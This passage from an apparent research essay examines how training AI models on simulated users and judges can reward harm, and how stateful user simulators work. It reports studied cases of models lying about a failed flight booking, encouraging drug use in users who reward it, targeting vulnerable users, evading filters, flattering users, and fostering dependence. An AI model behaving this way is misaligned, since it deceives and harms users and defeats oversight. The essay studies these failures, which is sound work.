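This suggests how a harmful correlation could appear during training even if there was none at the start. An early assistant may waste minutes on confused explanations, so training can free up time both to finish more of the exercise and to practise more. Once no wasted minutes are left, finishing more of the exercise means spending less time on practice.

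The theorem applies better to some later harms than to others. A user's time and effort are limited, so help with tonight's task can easily displace learning. Tone is different, because a warm reply can be as accurate as a cold one. In the month-long UK trial, warm assistants were no less helpful than reserved ones. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also keeps training from reaching the limit the theorem describes, and the theorem doesn't specify how soon the losses begin.

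Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can guarantee improvement by regularly replacing the machine's objective with one that covers whatever matters most at that point, provided the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. In the lesson example, someone would have to notice that students were getting too little practice and add practice to the objective. A judge that sees each student for the first time can't easily notice this.

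*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an objective can also go badly wrong by including something it should have left out. In its main example, an agent can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards a goal, or it can reach the goal and then wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective rewards the intermediate state even slightly, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying there. Similarly, an assistant judged partly on whether users feel understood might keep them talking without giving them the help they came for. But the agent in the example maximises reward over a long period, so the example applies more directly to judges that assess long-term use than to training on single episodes.

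### How hard training searches

Training can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a behaviour that is either present or absent in a reply, the shift in its frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's replies that contain it. If a model almost never produces a harmful reply, one round of optimisation may change little. Repeated rounds are more dangerous because each starts from a model that the previous round has already shifted.

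Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained for safety, which mostly behaved well in their scenarios. In each round, simulated users rated its conversations, which lasted one or two turns, and the researchers trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

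Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one scenario, the model had to book a flight with a tool that always failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A real traveller might only find out that there was no booking at the airport, so training had selected a behaviour whose harm is delayed. In a therapy scenario, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or use violence.

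The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests did not change.

These experiments are strong evidence that training can find harmful behaviour that is rewarded, but they provide little evidence of how often such behaviour is rewarded. The experiments included no real users, and the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harm. They also describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic. The models are old and small by current standards, although the same effects appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

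Nothing in the one- or two-turn conversations rewarded a plan that stretched over weeks. When the researchers gave a trained model room to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its reply, so it can't rule out strategic manipulation. But selection on short conversations was enough to produce the behaviour. (Exploratory runs with up to ten steps caused little additional harm, possibly because the training was unstable.)

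Effects can be much smaller when the judge isn't designed to reward harm so directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, against a language-model judge with a rubric for a single value, such as empathy or social harmony. They selected values that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasised these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

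A rubric that sounds kind can make a simulated judge reward the wrong thing, but most rubrics don't seem to do this reliably. It is also hard to extrapolate from a 3-point difference after 1,000 steps on one small model to a commercial assistant. Longer training might widen the gap, or the model might already have learned most of what the rubric rewards.

### What else shapes the assistant

Developers rarely train on a single score. They add examples of good behaviour, filter out bad conversations and combine several reward signals, and any of these could correct the harm. The drift penalty also limits the harm, but it limits useful changes too.

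Williams and colleagues tried two corrections. Mixing in safety data made little difference in the therapy scenario, even at up to 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about the flight, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling with questions that were harder for the filter to catch than false statements, such as whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

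Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction: subtracting just enough reward from agreement to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Of all the assistants that meet this condition, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The developer must know which behaviour to penalise and recognise it in a reply. This is possible for agreement with a false belief, at least if the developer knows the belief is false. The correction can't address any harm from an evening of helpful editing, because the replies contain nothing to penalise.

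In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

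This case involved quick thumbs ratings from real users rather than a simulated judge. OpenAI did not say what the main signal consisted of, so it may well have included simulated judges that worked as intended. The effect of the thumbs ratings also cannot be isolated, because the same update changed how the assistant used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the update's sycophancy, which none of the required evaluations measured. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, says that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use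 of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help discourage a style that users tire of, but not necessarily flattery that they keep enjoying.

OpenAI corrected the problem only after watching the released product. It completed the rollout of the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It could react this quickly because the flattery was obvious in individual replies. If the update had made people slightly worse at checking their own emails, OpenAI probably wouldn't have noticed in a weekend of monitoring.

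## Simulated people who carry state between sessions

A *stateful simulator* is a user simulator that saves a simulated person's state after each session and starts the next session from it. The developer who tested an email assistant on thirty fresh simulated users could instead simulate one woman using it on thirty evenings. If the simulation works, she may tire of the praise, come to depend on the checking, or hear from the client she promised too much to in the first week.

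### From one evening to the next

A typical cycle has five steps.

1. The program keeps a record of the person. Some entries stay fixed, such as her job and character, and others can change, such as her goals, her mood and her trust in the assistant.
2. During a session, a language model reads the record and writes her messages.
3. Afterwards, an update rule combines the old record with the conversation to produce a new record. The rule can be a formula, but it is often a written instruction to a language model, for example to lower her trust if she found a mistake.
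4. Between sessions, the program adds events from the rest of her life. A client replies, or a week goes by without any emails to check.
5. The next session starts from the new record, so the same praise may get a different reaction.

In the symbols used earlier, the record is an estimate of $h_t$, and steps 3 and 4 are an estimate of $f$, the function that describes how a person changes. A stateful simulated user is only as good as its estimate of $f$, which a fresh simulated user doesn't need.

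### Three recent designs

*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people for 60 days, with six time slots a day. At the start of each slot, the program delivers any events that are due, such as feedback on a paper. Each character then picks a goal for the next few hours, and a language model writes several versions of what happens, from good to bad. The program draws one version at random, because the model was otherwise biased toward good outcomes and the characters finished long projects unrealistically fast. A second step determines whether the action succeeds fully, partly or not at all, and updates the character's record and a shared world.

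Characters learn of a change only when it becomes visible to them, as people do with delayed effects in real life. The woman with the emails, for example, doesn't know about her mistake until the client writes back. But the characters interact mainly with one another, and Gong and colleagues present testing AI assistants as a possible later use.

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) builds its simulated users around beliefs, desires and intentions. The program uses the time, place, weather and recent events to work out what the person might want. It retrieves nine candidate intentions, ranks them and draws one, with probabilities that fall steeply with rank (about 63% for the first and 23% for the second). During the conversation, it stores the information in each reply, infers the user's emotion and decides whether the user carries on. If a reply is too similar to something in memory, the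 simulated user reacts negatively.

Their long test covers up to ten events in a user's life, but it measures whether the assistant can keep track of the user's preferences. Those preferences stay the same across events by design, so the test can't show an assistant changing them.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a three-part record of the simulated user. One part holds unresolved goals, the history of the user's trust and a summary of the conversation. Another holds traits that change slowly, such as values and the user's attitude to the assistant, and the third holds passing states such as mood. A language model updates the record at every turn. Wang and colleagues describe the entries as control variables for the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind.

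The table gives the closest match to trust, fatigue and dependence in each design.

| Design | Trust | Fatigue | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Each character's view of the other characters | Interests that can fade | No clear match |
| Duan and colleagues | No clear match | A negative reaction to repeated replies | No clear match |
| Wang and colleagues | A history of trust and an attitude to the assistant | Mood | No clear match |

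The simulated mechanisms match fatigue only loosely, because the reaction to repeated replies depends on a fixed similarity threshold, whereas a doctor's attention to warnings declines gradually. To represent dependence, a simulated person's state would need at least two values, one for liking and one for wanting, with rules that let one rise while the other falls, because a single score for satisfaction or attitude can't represent someone who enjoys the assistant less but misses it more.

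### A state that never moves

Recording a simulated person's trust is of little use if the recorded value never changes. In *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), language models played users of a Chinese AI assistant. During each conversation they repeatedly rated, from 1 to 5, progress towards their goal, emotional fit, ease of understanding, and how well the assistant suited their preferred style. Among the four models that used a plain five-point scale, the share of sessions in which none of the ratings changed was 8.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 26.0% for GPT-5.2 and 82.0% for Hunyuan-3.

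Some of these constant ratings may be right, since a short, smooth conversation can leave a person equally content throughout. But the models started from the same pool of 150 real conversations, so such a wide range must come partly from the models.

Six other models got descriptions of the behaviour each score stands for and had to cite evidence before rating. At most 5.7% of their sessions were frozen. The descriptions probably helped, although Hong and colleagues note that the comparison was not controlled, because the two groups contained different models.

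A simulated user's state can change in unrealistic ways. When a simulated user reacted badly, for instance by disliking a reply, its average rating for progress dropped from 4.05 to 2.32. The drop is consistent with the reaction, but the same model produced both, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the agreement as proof that the hidden states are realistic. All of these ratings also come from within one session.

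### Rules for anger and trust

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed update rules. Its simulated users have a score from 0 to 100 for negative emotion, labelled anger in the instructions, and another for trust. After each reply, a language model changes both scores by up to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases. A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points, and a reply that deals with the user's actual concern is worth 3 to 5. An approach loses its effect after the second or third use. If trust is below 20 and doesn't improve for two or three turns, the user becomes colder.

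These rules are plausible, but they are based on the designers' view of people. Gains and losses have the same limits, for example, although large gains normally require several good turns first. A simulated user who loses 8 points of trust over a confident mistake could regain them after two solid replies. But in the betting game described earlier, people who had seen five confident mistakes bet less, and were still doing so dozens of questions later.

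Zhu and colleagues checked their simulator against people. In 4,416 comparisons, a human annotator played the user with two assistants side by side and chose the one that handled the situation better. The resulting ranking of assistants correlated at 0.82 with the main simulator's, so the simulator can rank assistants roughly as people do after a short conversation. But because the annotators only picked winners, their choices can't confirm that real anger and trust rise and fall by the amounts in the rules.

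### Small errors over many sessions

An update rule that is slightly wrong after one session can be badly wrong after sixty. Suppose users' trust starts at 100 and falls by 1% of its current value per session with one assistant and by 2% with another. After one session the scores are 99 and 98, but after sixty they are about 55 and 30. A simulator that confuses the two rates would be off by at most one point in any single-session check.

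Short studies of real people can't easily provide the rate either. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial would need about 3,500 people per group to detect the one-point difference after the first session (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). After sixty sessions, fewer than ten per group would be enough, though some extra variation between people would raise that number in practice. Long studies are therefore much better at measuring slow change, but they require following people for sixty sessions.

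Data on long-term use are scarce. Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies own most of the records that come from outside trials. Trials give researchers more control, but participants drop out, and those who stay may behave differently because they know their conversations are logged. Even complete logs would omit what happened between sessions, such as an angry phone call from a client, so researchers would have to collect that separately.

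Mitchell and colleagues also criticise long simulations. Most current simulators cover only a few sessions. Over longer periods, a person's state can take more paths, and the models begin to produce unrealistic ones. It is hard to keep a simulated person recognisable while letting events change her. Simulators also can't reveal kinds of risk absent from their training data, a serious limitation when the purpose is to find harms nobody has yet noticed.

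The 60-day run by Gong and colleagues shows how a long simulation can go wrong without any single day looking odd. For comparison, they had a language model write each new day from the whole scenario and everything that had happened so far. Having that history evidently didn't keep the characters from repeating themselves. An evaluating model judged 73.5% of the resulting actions to be near-duplicates, compared with 22.3% for the full simulator.

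Scores for consistency can hide this. When the researchers stopped the characters from forming new goals, the share of time slots without an active project reached 30% within two weeks, compared with 1% in the full system. The consistency score went up, from 53.6 to 58.5. People who do nothing new are easy to keep consistent. (The same model both generated and judged these lives, and each version ran only once.)

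Gong and colleagues say their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not faithfulness to real people. The simulation was cheap to run; they estimate that a week for ten characters cost $6.83, or about 10 cents per character per day.

### When the treatment changes the person

Another problem would remain even with the right update rule. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) considers a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to either a health coach who uses technical language or one who speaks in general terms. The description doesn't specify how athletic the man is, so the language model fills that in from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone who rarely exercises with the other, in which case the experiment compares two different men.

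Let $L$ be what the description specifies about a person, $x$ everything it leaves open, $a$ the treatment and $Y$ the rating. A real randomised trial and a simulated one estimate, respectively,

$$\sum_x P(x \mid L)\,E[Y \mid a, x, L] \qquad\qquad \sum_x P(x \mid a, L)\,E[Y \mid a, x, L]$$

The mix of people is the same for every treatment on the left, but depends on the treatment on the right. Language models learn from records of ordinary life, in which athletes are more likely to end up with technical coaches.

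Suppose athletes rate any coach 6 and everyone else rates any coach 8, so the two coaches are equally good. If 70% of the simulated men become athletes when the coach is technical and 30% when the coach is general, the average ratings are 6.6 and 7.4. The general coach then appears 0.8 points better.

Lin and colleagues detect this with *negative control outcomes*, which are facts about the person that the treatment can't have changed. A researcher could ask each simulated man after the conversation whether he competed in sports at school. If 70% say yes in one condition and 30% in the other, the simulation has changed his past. Lin and colleagues measure the shift as

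$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|q_{\text{technical}}(z) - q_{\text{general}}(z)\right|$$

where $q_{\text{technical}}(z)$ and $q_{\text{general}}(z)$ are the shares of simulated men who give answer $z$ after talking to each coach. Here it comes to 0.4. Small samples give a value above zero by chance alone, and a question unrelated to the hidden differences may miss them. Lin and colleagues found evidence of such drift in several families of models.

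To reduce the bias, they ask the simulated users in both conditions for the missing detail, choose one of the answers at random and add it to the description used in both conditions. This helped when the detail was relevant to both the treatment and the outcome. Adding less relevant details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse.

A stored record leaves the model less to guess if it states the man's athletic history before the first session. But if the model guesses that he is an athlete and the update rule saves the guess, he remains one for the rest of the month. Long simulations also limit which questions researchers can use as a check. A change in trust may be the effect they want to measure, so they can only use questions about facts from before the first session.

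### A test against a real month

The four-week trial of warm and reserved assistants described earlier would be a good test of a simulator because it measured liking and wanting repeatedly. Some effects grew over the four weeks, some shrank and some never appeared.

1. The researchers fit the update rule to some of the participants and set the others aside. They also set aside one whole condition, such as the mildly warm assistant, so that the simulator has to predict the effects of an assistant it has no data on.
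2. Each simulated participant starts with what one of the remaining people reported before the trial, and nothing later. It then talks to the same assistant on the same weekdays. Replaying the real transcripts would give away how the person reacted.
3. The simulated participants answer the same questions on the same days.
4. The researchers compare the differences between conditions and how these change. The warm assistants' lead in engagement should shrink from about 11 points to 4, sadness at losing the AI should grow, and emotional health should not differ. The last result matters because a simulator built to find harm may find it everywhere.
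5. They run the same comparison with fresh simulated users and with a simple forecast in which nothing changes after the first week. A stateful simulator that can't beat both isn't worth its complexity. The match between two random halves of the real participants shows how good a prediction could reasonably be.

A language model's training data may include the published results, so the model could reproduce them without simulating anyone. The safest test would therefore use a trial that is still running, with the predictions recorded before the results come in.

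A simulator could also match the average changes in wanting and liking while getting individuals wrong. In the real trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, but a simulator in which everyone changes a little could produce the same averages with hardly anyone like that. Even reproducing the trial completely would only show that the simulator works for a month of short, paid conversations, and would be little evidence about a year of use by people who chose the assistant themselves.

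### A belief that feeds on itself

A simulation can be useful without passing this test if the question is whether something could happen. Mitchell and colleagues cite several simulations of mental-health risks, including one by Chandra and colleagues (2026), who studied how flattering chatbots might draw people into delusions. Their simulated user carries a belief from one exchange to the next and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The chatbot tends to favour whatever the user already thinks. Even this ideal reasoner could spiral into near-certainty about something false. This could still happen when the chatbot said only true things, and when the user knew it might be flattering her.

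An invented example shows how true statements can do this. The woman with the emails thinks there is a 60% chance that a client is about to leave, although he isn't. Every evening the assistant mentions one true fact that fits her suspicion, such as a slow reply, and omits those that don't. She treats each fact as a fair sample of the evidence, and each one doubles her odds that he is leaving. After one evening she is 75% sure, and after five she is 98% sure. Five fresh simulated users would each go from 60% to 75%, which might not worry anyone.

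If she knew the assistant always chose agreeable facts, she would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%. Knowing only that it sometimes does so protects her less, because she can't tell which facts to discount.

These simulations assume a rule for how people change their minds. Real people may be more stubborn or more gullible than the rule implies, and they talk to colleagues who disagree with them. The simulations therefore can't predict how many users will spiral, or how fast. They can show that a rational user can spiral even when the chatbot doesn't lie, so developers can't rule this out by only preventing false statements.

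### Rewarding a change in the person

The main objection to stateful simulators is to using them in training. If the reward depends on how the simulated person feels or behaves weeks later, the assistant can raise the reward by serving her better or by changing her into someone who gives higher ratings.

Suppose the assistant can explain its corrections or leave the explanations out. With explanations, the woman rates every evening 7. Without them, she rates the first evening 6 and each later evening 0.1 higher than the one before, because she is losing the ability to manage alone and so values the help more. A simulated judge with no memory of earlier evenings prefers the explanations, 7 to 6. Over thirty evenings, a perfectly accurate stateful simulator gives a total of 210 with explanations and 223.5 without them. Training against this more accurate simulator therefore selects the assistant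 that leaves her less able to manage alone.

Resetting the judge hides slow harm, but it also means the assistant can't earn reward in a later session for what it does to a person today. This doesn't fully prevent manipulation, since the experiments by Williams and colleagues produced manipulative habits with conversations of one or two turns. Still, a reward that spans a month adds an incentive to influence a person now for later gain, which a single-episode reward lacks.

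Mitchell and colleagues propose turning long-term measures of users into constraints or rewards for training. Zhu and colleagues already do something similar within conversations of up to eight turns. Part of their training signal for each reply is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{fall in anger}}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{rise in trust}}{100}$$

so the assistant gets credit directly for making the simulated user trust it more. That is good if the assistant deserves the trust. In one of their examples, a customer wants a refund after the deadline. The trained assistant says it will log a request for the missing feature and apply a credit, and the customer's trust ends at 58, compared with 8 for the untrained assistant. The conversation ends before any credit could arrive. A stored state hasn't removed the problem of ratings that come before the outcome.

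The assistant can also learn the quirks of the update rule. Training raised a small model's score from −22.4 to 22.4 with the simulator used for training, and from −23.7 to 16.6 with a second language model playing the users. Most of the gain carried over, and scores on two outside tests also rose, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one simulator. But the second simulator used the same user profiles and scoring targets. Changing the simulator lowered the trained model's score most in scenes that called for comfort or rapport, where Zhu and colleagues suspect that the two simulators weight warmth differently. The human annotators compared only the 15 off-the-shelf models, so we don't know whether real people would trust the trained one more.

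Choosing a better objective may not solve this. Carroll and colleagues, whose recommender gained by converting Bob to conspiracy theories, compared eight methods of scoring an AI that can change the people it serves. Each method either could allow harmful influence or made the AI too cautious to be of much use.

### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). During training, later outcomes don't change the reward for a step. The future affects the reward only through an overseer, who judges each step when it occurs and considers where it is likely to lead.

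In one experiment, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the model is rewarded for passing the tests, ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests. In the researchers' method, an overseer scores the tests on their merits, so the model gains nothing in the first step from making the second one easier.

An overseer could give the email assistant a lower score for leaving out explanations on the first evening, regardless of how the woman would rate it a month later. The assistant then has no reason to make her dependent, but it can learn only the long-term benefits that the overseer recognises in advance. An overseer who knows the research on difficult practice might approve of the demanding tutor, but another might notice only that the student is annoyed.

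A stateful simulator could supply forecasts to the overseer. But if the overseer just converts each forecast into a score, the reward again depends on the simulated future, which restores the incentive to shape that future. Hindsight ratings carry the same risk when the outcome is a change in the user's own mind, though there is much less to manipulate when it is something like whether a vacuum cleaner picks up dog hair.

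Wang and colleagues show a simulated state to a second model, which uses it to write a reply to each message. They then train an assistant to imitate those replies without seeing the state. They do not reward the assistant for changing the state in any direction. The assistant improved on every personalisation measure they report, but it can account for delayed effects only as well as the model it imitates.

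| Arrangement | Slow effects it can take into account | Incentive to shape the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh judge, reward for each episode | Those a judge can infer from one episode | None across sessions, though harmful habits can still score well |
| Stateful simulator, reward for later states | Those the update rule gets right | Strong |
| Reward for each step, with far-sighted approval | Those the overseer foresees | Weak while later outcomes stay out of the reward |
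| Stateful simulator for testing only | Those the update rule gets right | Weak, unless developers choose among many versions by this test |

### Real people for the long spans

A more modest plan uses simulated users only for people's reactions within a conversation, where researchers can check them against real messages, and relies on real people for evidence on anything that takes weeks. This plan does not need a trustworthy $f$.

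The most direct method is a long-run control group. When a developer changes an assistant, a random share of users keeps the old version for several months. The developer compares how the two groups are doing, including what they can do without help and what happened to those who left. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, about the smallest the UK trial could rule out, a developer would need roughly 6,300 people per group. A large service has enough users for that, but persuading them to answer surveys and take tests without the assistant is harder.

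The developer may have replaced the assistant by the time the results arrive. The results stay useful for longer if the study varies a trait, as the UK trial did with warmth, because the next model will also have some amount of that trait.

Developers can also look for early measures that predict later outcomes, as Google did with the quality of its advertisements. The measure has to predict which assistants lead to better outcomes, not just which people do better. Keen students may enjoy the first week of tutoring more and also learn more, but a more enjoyable tutor won't necessarily teach anyone better. In the UK trial, first-session engagement would have been a poor guide to health. A short task done without the assistant might be a better early measure of lost skill. Before relying on it, a developer would need several long studies in which the assistants that lowered scores on the task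 also left people less able months later. Some control groups would have to continue after that, because the early measure can stop predicting the outcome once assistants are trained on it.

Simulations have a clear advantage for questions that are too dangerous to put to real people, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. For example, nobody should assign a person in a mental-health crisis to an assistant that may encourage delusions. A simulated user in crisis can draw out a harmful reply, and clinicians can recognise the reply as harmful without knowing whether the simulated user is realistic. Predicting how a real person would be doing a month later is much harder, because nobody can ethically run an experiment to collect the data needed to check the prediction.
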